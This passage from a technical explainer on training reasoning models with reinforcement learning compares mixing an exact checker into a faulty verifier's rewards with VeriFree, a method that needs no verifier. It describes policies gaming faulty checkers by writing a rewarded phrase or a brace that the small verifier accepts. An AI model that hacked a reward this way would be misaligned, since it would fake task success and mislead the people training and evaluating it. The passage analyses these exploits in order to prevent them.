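Another option is to let a trusted verifier supply the reward on some steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic tasks by alternating between the faulty checker and an exact one. Where the faulty checker alone caused a plateau, using the exact checker on one step in ten was enough for the policy to keep improving, though more slowly than with the exact checker alone. Where the faulty checker caused a collapse, using the exact one on one step in ten only delayed the collapse somewhat, and preventing it required the exact checker on every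 second step.

In most cases, the policy kept writing the rewarded phrase but also learned to solve the problem. The faulty checker then accepted every response, so all advantages on its steps were zero and the policy learned only from the exact steps.

A brace in the answer box can't coexist with a correct answer in this way, so the result may not carry over. For a rough calculation, suppose the small verifier accepts a brace with probability *a* and the oracle never does. Using the oracle on a fraction *f* of the steps then lowers the average reward for a brace to (1 − *f*)*a*. With *a* = 0.9, that is 0.81 for one step in ten and 0.45 for every second step. At 0.45, honest attempts earn more than a brace on any problem that the policy solves at least half of the time. On problems that it never solves, the brace still earns more for any *f* below 1. The oracle gives every failure a reward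 of zero, so its steps don't push the policy away from braces on those problems.

At GPT-4o's rate, grading one step in ten of a 700-step run would cost about $1,250, and grading every second step would cost about $6,300. Egashira and colleagues' experiment used an exact checker that could not make mistakes, but a language model used as the oracle would become another verifier for the policy to exploit.

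### Training without a verifier

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* removes the verifier altogether. In its method, VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the program then inserts the reference answer where the policy's own answer would go. The reward is the probability that the policy assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. If *x* is the problem, *z* the reasoning, *y* the policy's answer, *y*\* the reference answer and π the policy, then

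$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big] = \pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The left side is the average reward from a verifier that accepts only an exact copy of the reference answer. VeriFree computes this average directly instead of sampling an answer and checking it, which also reduces the noise in the updates. The policy can't earn reward by answering with a brace, because its own answer is never judged.

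VeriFree sacrifices tolerance for other notations. The two sides match the true accuracy only if a single string counts as correct. In the angle problem from the first section, reasoning that leads the policy to write 45° will usually leave little probability for the reference answer π/4, so a correct solution earns almost no reward. Small verifiers are meant to correct this kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding equivalent reference answers helped only slightly.

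The published tests mostly avoid this weakness because the training set, about 61,000 questions from Ma and colleagues' collection, includes only questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, VeriFree scored 67.2% with an 8-billion-parameter policy, compared with 65.9% for training with a verifier model. With 4 billion parameters the scores were 63.5% and 63.0%, and with 1.7 billion they were 46.9% and 47.0%. VeriFree did about as well as training with a verifier model on short answers, and it needs no second model in memory. A harder test would include matrices, piecewise functions and answers in full sentences, which have many more correct forms.
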